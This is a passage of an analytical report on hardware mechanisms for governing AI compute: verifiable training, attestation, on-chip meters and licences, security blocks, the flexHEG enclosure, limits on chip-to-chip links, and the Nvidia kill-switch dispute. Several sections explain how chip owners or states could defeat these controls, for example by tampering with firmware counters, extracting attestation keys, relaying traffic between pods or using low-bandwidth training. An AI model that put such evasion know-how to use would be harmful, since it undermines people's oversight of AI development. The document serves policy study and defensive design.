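Other researchers have obtained exact matches on different chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at higher precision than the final model needed and recorded which way the program rounded in doubtful cases, so that the auditor could copy those choices. This worked on three types of GPU, with models of up to 117 million weights. Badash and colleagues wrote a CPU program that imitates the tensor cores bit for bit, so the developer doesn't have to change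 anything. It handles FP16, BF16 and FP8 on chips up to the H100's generation, but not the 4-bit arithmetic of Blackwell and Rubin.

In the largest of these tests, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum from the start. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary CPU and get identical bits. Training ran about five times slower than with standard optimised software, at roughly 5% utilisation. The method also relies on a proprietary library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model. No frontier developer would willingly accept that slowdown, so for now tolerances and matching hardware are more realistic choices.

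### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could reduce the need for reruns, which expose a developer's code and data, at least to a trusted cluster. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100 can work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Through attestation, the GPU can sign a report of its identity, firmware and security settings, and the server's CPU can sign a hash of the software it loaded at the start. An auditor compares that hash with the hash of a program both sides have approved. The approved program could also keep a signed log of the data it read and the steps it completed.

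A matching hash shows which software started, but not that the software is harmless. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that hash. The hash must also cover the training script and settings, because general AI software can run almost any model its user loads later.

The auditor must also trust the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a client loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a state, which could take them apart in its own laboratories. A government may also distrust the company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues count this problem among the severe security challenges and add that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

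Confidential computing also hides a customer's work from the cloud provider. Unless the customer agrees to share the signed reports, the provider can judge that work only from outside signals, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic.

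## Limits and licences built into the hardware

Auditors who measure a chip's power or rerun parts of a training log learn what the chip did only afterwards. More ambitious proposals would have the chip count its own work and slow down or stop when it reaches a limit. Most of these designs have not been built.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a system into a meter, a licence and a throttle. The meter measures how much work the chip has done. The licence is a small signed file that sets how much work the chip may do. It is unrelated to the export licence a seller needs to ship the chip. The throttle slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance.

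### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest meter would use counters that already exist. An H100 records its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power use. A protected part of the chip could read these counters at set times and sign the totals with the chip's secret key, and an auditor could then check the signature with the public key.

Ansari considers this design the weakest against a dishonest owner, because firmware can access the counters, which were designed for debugging. If somebody changed a number before the chip signed it, the signature would prove only that the number came from the right chip. That risk may be acceptable with a cooperative cloud company under domestic law.

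The designer of a meter also has to decide what it counts. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer circuits separately, along with memory traffic, link traffic, energy and clock cycles. A meter on the floating-point circuits alone would miss any work the owner moved to integers, and an H100 multiplies 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers. Counting several things also makes tampering easier to notice, since a chip that drew full power for a week but reported few operations would look suspicious.

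### A licence from issue to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing system that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence contains the chip's ID, a licence ID and an allowance, which in Petrie's example is 10^15 clock ticks.

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID, by email if necessary, with any information the regulator wants about the user and purpose.
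2. The regulator signs a licence with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip and that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence ID, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work, subtracting one for each tick.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets a new licence.

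The chip doesn't need an internet connection, so researchers call this offline licensing. An H100's clock ticks up to 1.83 billion times a second, so the licence lasts

10^15 ÷ 1.83 billion ≈ 546,000 seconds, or about 6.3 days

A stolen chip would stop working within a week or so, unless the thief also had a stock of unused licences. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Switching the chip off cancels the rest of the current licence.

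Existing chips may not have enough suitable memory to record the licence IDs. The record has to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite, such as microscopic fuses that the chip can blow only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. At one bit per licence, five years of 6.3-day licences would need 289 bits. A chip with only 100 spare bits would need licences that last at least 18 days to cover the same period, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long.

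Petrie chose clock ticks because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. They don't measure operations, though, so a regulator enforcing a training threshold would want an allowance counted in operations. Suppose each licence allows 10^21 operations, so that 10,000 licences add up to the EU's threshold of 10^25. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would use up its licence in 29 days. On a Rubin GPU, the time depends on how the meter counts low-precision operations. The table assumes 40% utilisation in BF16 and 20% in 4-bit arithmetic.

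| What the licence limits | Time in BF16 | Operations in BF16 | Time at 4 bits | Operations at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations, all counted equally | 7.2 days | 10^21 | 1.7 days | 10^21 |
| 10^21 operations, with a 4-bit one counted as a quarter | 7.2 days | 10^21 | 6.6 days | 4 × 10^21 |
| One week of clock ticks | 7 days | 9.7 × 10^20 | 7 days | 4.2 × 10^21 |

Weighting operations by bit length would let the owner do four times as much 4-bit work as the licences are meant to allow, so a meter for a training threshold should count every operation equally, whatever its bit length, as the European Commission does. Counting clock ticks is good enough for disabling stolen chips. The best meter would keep a separate count for each number format and leave the weighting to the regulator, so that it could be changed without redesigning the chip.

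Even if a chip counted its operations perfectly, its total would differ from the one used in EU law. The chip would count repeated calculations and failed experiments, which the EU leaves out. For Google's PaLM, the repeated calculations alone would have raised the total by a quarter. The chip would also count operations used to answer chatbot users. A company with millions of users needs a huge allowance for inference, and a simple meter can't stop it from using that allowance for training.

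### Thousands of small locks

If a licence check is in firmware, one flaw can unlock every chip with the same firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of separate locks, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as sending data left or right.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the regulator. The regulator signs it and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuit, then adds to its allowance. Each operation the block lets through uses one unit. At zero, the block stops performing its function, so the chip can no longer calculate correctly. A licence won't work a second time because it contains the wrong random number, and an attacker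 who reads the public key can't sign new licences.

The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add defences against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. Designers would have more trouble fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout and making sure that every useful route through the chip passes through at least one of them.

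To unlock one chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie wants to protect against a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips, so an attack that takes weeks per chip is not a serious threat. The design also puts several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, in case quantum computers become able to forge signatures.

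### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Security blocks limit how much work a chip does but can't identify that work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG that could do both. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect them.

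The guarantee processor can encrypt the chip's output and sign statements about its work. Processors in different enclosures can combine their records, so a developer could prove that a model's training stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number, the code or the data. The processor can also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run above a threshold unless the owner has a licence. It needs new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, and blocks the AI chip if the update doesn't arrive.

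If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than 10,000 exposed blocks, but one flaw could defeat it. Speed is also a concern because a Rubin GPU exchanges terabytes of data every second with the other GPUs in its rack, and Ansari finds no published work on how much a guarantee processor would slow this traffic. The enclosure must also let out heat, and technicians can't open it for repairs.

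O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms in large clusters. If one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, a 54-day run on 16,384 chips would lose two or three chips. Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training Llama 3, so two or three more would be bearable.

### Limits on links between chips

A chip could also restrict which other chips it works with. Large training runs need fast links between chips, while a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to use this difference. A fixed pod is a set group of chips that can exchange data with each other at full speed but have only a slow connection to anything outside. An adjustable cap lets a regulator raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect, and the chips check each other's signed identities before they exchange data. Encrypting the links would help enforce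 either limit, because outside chips wouldn't have the keys.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips. Ansari cites a proposal to hold traffic outside a pod below 1 gigabyte per second, but knows of no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate work.

A rough calculation shows why the number is hard to choose. Suppose the pods are training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, each pod has 1 gigabyte per second in total, and the pods exchange 32-bit corrections after every step:

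2 × 671 billion × 4 bytes ÷ 1 billion bytes per second ≈ 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes

The run's 235,000 steps would take 40 years. The limit would hardly affect inference. If each of the 128 chips generated 1,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, the pod would send out about half a megabyte per second, or 1/2,000 of the limit.

The rule's wording matters a great deal. If it allowed each chip its own gigabyte per second, a pod would have 128 gigabytes per second, each exchange would take 42 seconds, and all the exchanges in the run would take less than four months.

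Low-bandwidth training is a bigger problem. The methods behind Covenant-72B cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. If they worked equally well on this larger model, the pods would spend just over three days exchanging data over the whole run, even with each pod limited to 1 gigabyte per second. To stretch that to two years, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 4.6 megabytes per second. A pod could still send out its text, but the limit would be only nine times the bandwidth it needs, down from 2,000 times. Loading a new model of the same size, at 4.5 bits per weight, would take 23 hours.

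A pod can also do a lot of computation by itself. A pod of 128 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would take more than six years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A pod of 128 Rubin GPUs using 4-bit arithmetic at 20% utilisation would reach it in about four months, without sending any data outside the pod. A regulator would have to keep reducing the pod size as chips improved, yet operators increasingly want large groups of chips for inference too. Google, for example, links up to 1,152 of its TPU 8i inference chips.

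A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would also do little to hinder reinforcement learning. Pods that write practice answers only need to send text and receive updated weights, which would take about six minutes per update for the model above.

O'Gara and colleagues add that an owner might need to tamper with only a few chips to get around limits on links between pods, because those chips could then carry data from one pod to another. Under a licensing system, the owner would have to tamper with every chip. The researchers also expect better distributed training to weaken limits on links more than it weakens licences or location checks.

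### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because one version is easier to build than another.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks in software, limits on a cluster's outside network |
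| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, security blocks, flexHEG, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Link limits inside the chip, training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

Software location checks have advanced since then, as Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its own version. Mechanisms inside the chip were less developed. Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter for governance, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), from the same month, describes full on-chip governance as unavailable for most hardware.

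The closest precedents are commercial. Intel On Demand makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own. In 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Both show that a manufacturer can sell a chip with some of its performance restricted, but neither company had to design the restrictions to withstand an attack by a foreign government.

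Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the work began in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Sales growth gives a rough check on the four-year figure for metered chips to spread. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would make up 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four. But those older chips would be the entire stock from before the change, which was already about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. A developer needs only a small fraction of that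 to train a frontier model.

Updating existing chips would be much faster. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a firmware prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six, ready for use within a year. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of flexHEG could be designed, tested and ready to add to existing chips in under two years. Both estimates cover only the engineering, not whether anyone would fund it. Baker and colleagues also see a role for separate devices that intercept traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be attached to existing hardware, though the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

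Manufacturers have had little reason to start building governance features into their chips. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. A company could then develop the features to protect itself from losing a market to those restrictions, as happened to Nvidia with the H20.

### Attacks by the chip's owner

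A usage limit has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and can experiment on it for years, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders.

The record is discouraging even for easier problems. Researchers repeatedly broke SGX, the protected area in many Intel CPUs, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining from one card. Petrie's firmware design has the same weakness, because a chip that accepts a faulty release from its manufacturer can keep using it unless the owner installs a later update that blocks it.

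Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for software bugs, many of which existing techniques can deal with. A well-funded group outside government could also attack some chips physically. A state has laboratories that can alter individual circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The more serious danger from a state is sabotage during design or manufacture, which could put the same hidden flaw into every chip.

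### Off switches and the dispute over back doors

A chip that needs a current licence to run can be shut down by withholding renewal, even if nobody can send it a command to stop. An attacker who blocks renewals therefore shuts down each chip once its allowance runs out. Stealing the regulator's key would let an attacker issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key could disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies include backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that companies have time to restore a lost connection. Longer licences make accidents less harmful but delay a deliberate shutdown.

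The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how sensitive the subject is. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and documents about possible "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia could track chips and disable them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

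Nvidia followed its denial with a blog post on 5 August by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post seemed aimed at American lawmakers as much as at Beijing. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act, then a new bill, left room for later measures such as remote kill switches.

In Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use the company's GPUs. Reber argued that phone owners can choose whether to use remote wipe, whereas a switch wired into a chip would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and it reduced users' trust.

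Some of this criticism does not apply to the designs described above, because they are public, the owner would know about them, and a government could limit them to data-centre chips. But the warning about a single point of failure applies to openly announced switches as much as to secret ones, and an authority that licensed millions of chips would be an attractive target for attackers.

Hardware controls also carry commercial risk. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) said that proven back doors would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. A foreign buyer might reasonably prefer a slower chip to one that stops working if the US government withholds a signature. Ansari expects importing countries to resist for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely.

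### Tamper evidence, open designs and shared control

Ansari argues that a chip doesn't have to withstand every attack by a state if attacks leave traces that inspectors can find. Suppose a country has declared 10,000 sealed chips and secretly opens 1,000 of them to build an unlicensed cluster. Inspectors who examined just 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one broken seal. This approach suits a treaty that lets inspectors visit the chips. Inspectors won't see smuggled chips, so the locks on those chips have to withstand attack.

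Open designs are meant to reassure buyers. Petrie and colleagues want every part of flexHEG to be open to inspection, so that Chinese and American engineers could both look for back doors. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Buyers would have to take apart a random sample of chips, photograph the circuits and compare them with the plans. Baker and colleagues list making that comparison reliably as an unsolved problem.

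With the right voting rule, sharing control would keep one government from shutting down another's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain actions could require the approval of all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. Requiring unanimity is the cautious choice for approving an unusually large training run, but it would be dangerous for routine licence renewals, because any one government could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If three of five signatures were enough, blocking a renewal would take three governments. Petrie and colleagues also consider guaranteeing some uses so that no later vote could revoke them.
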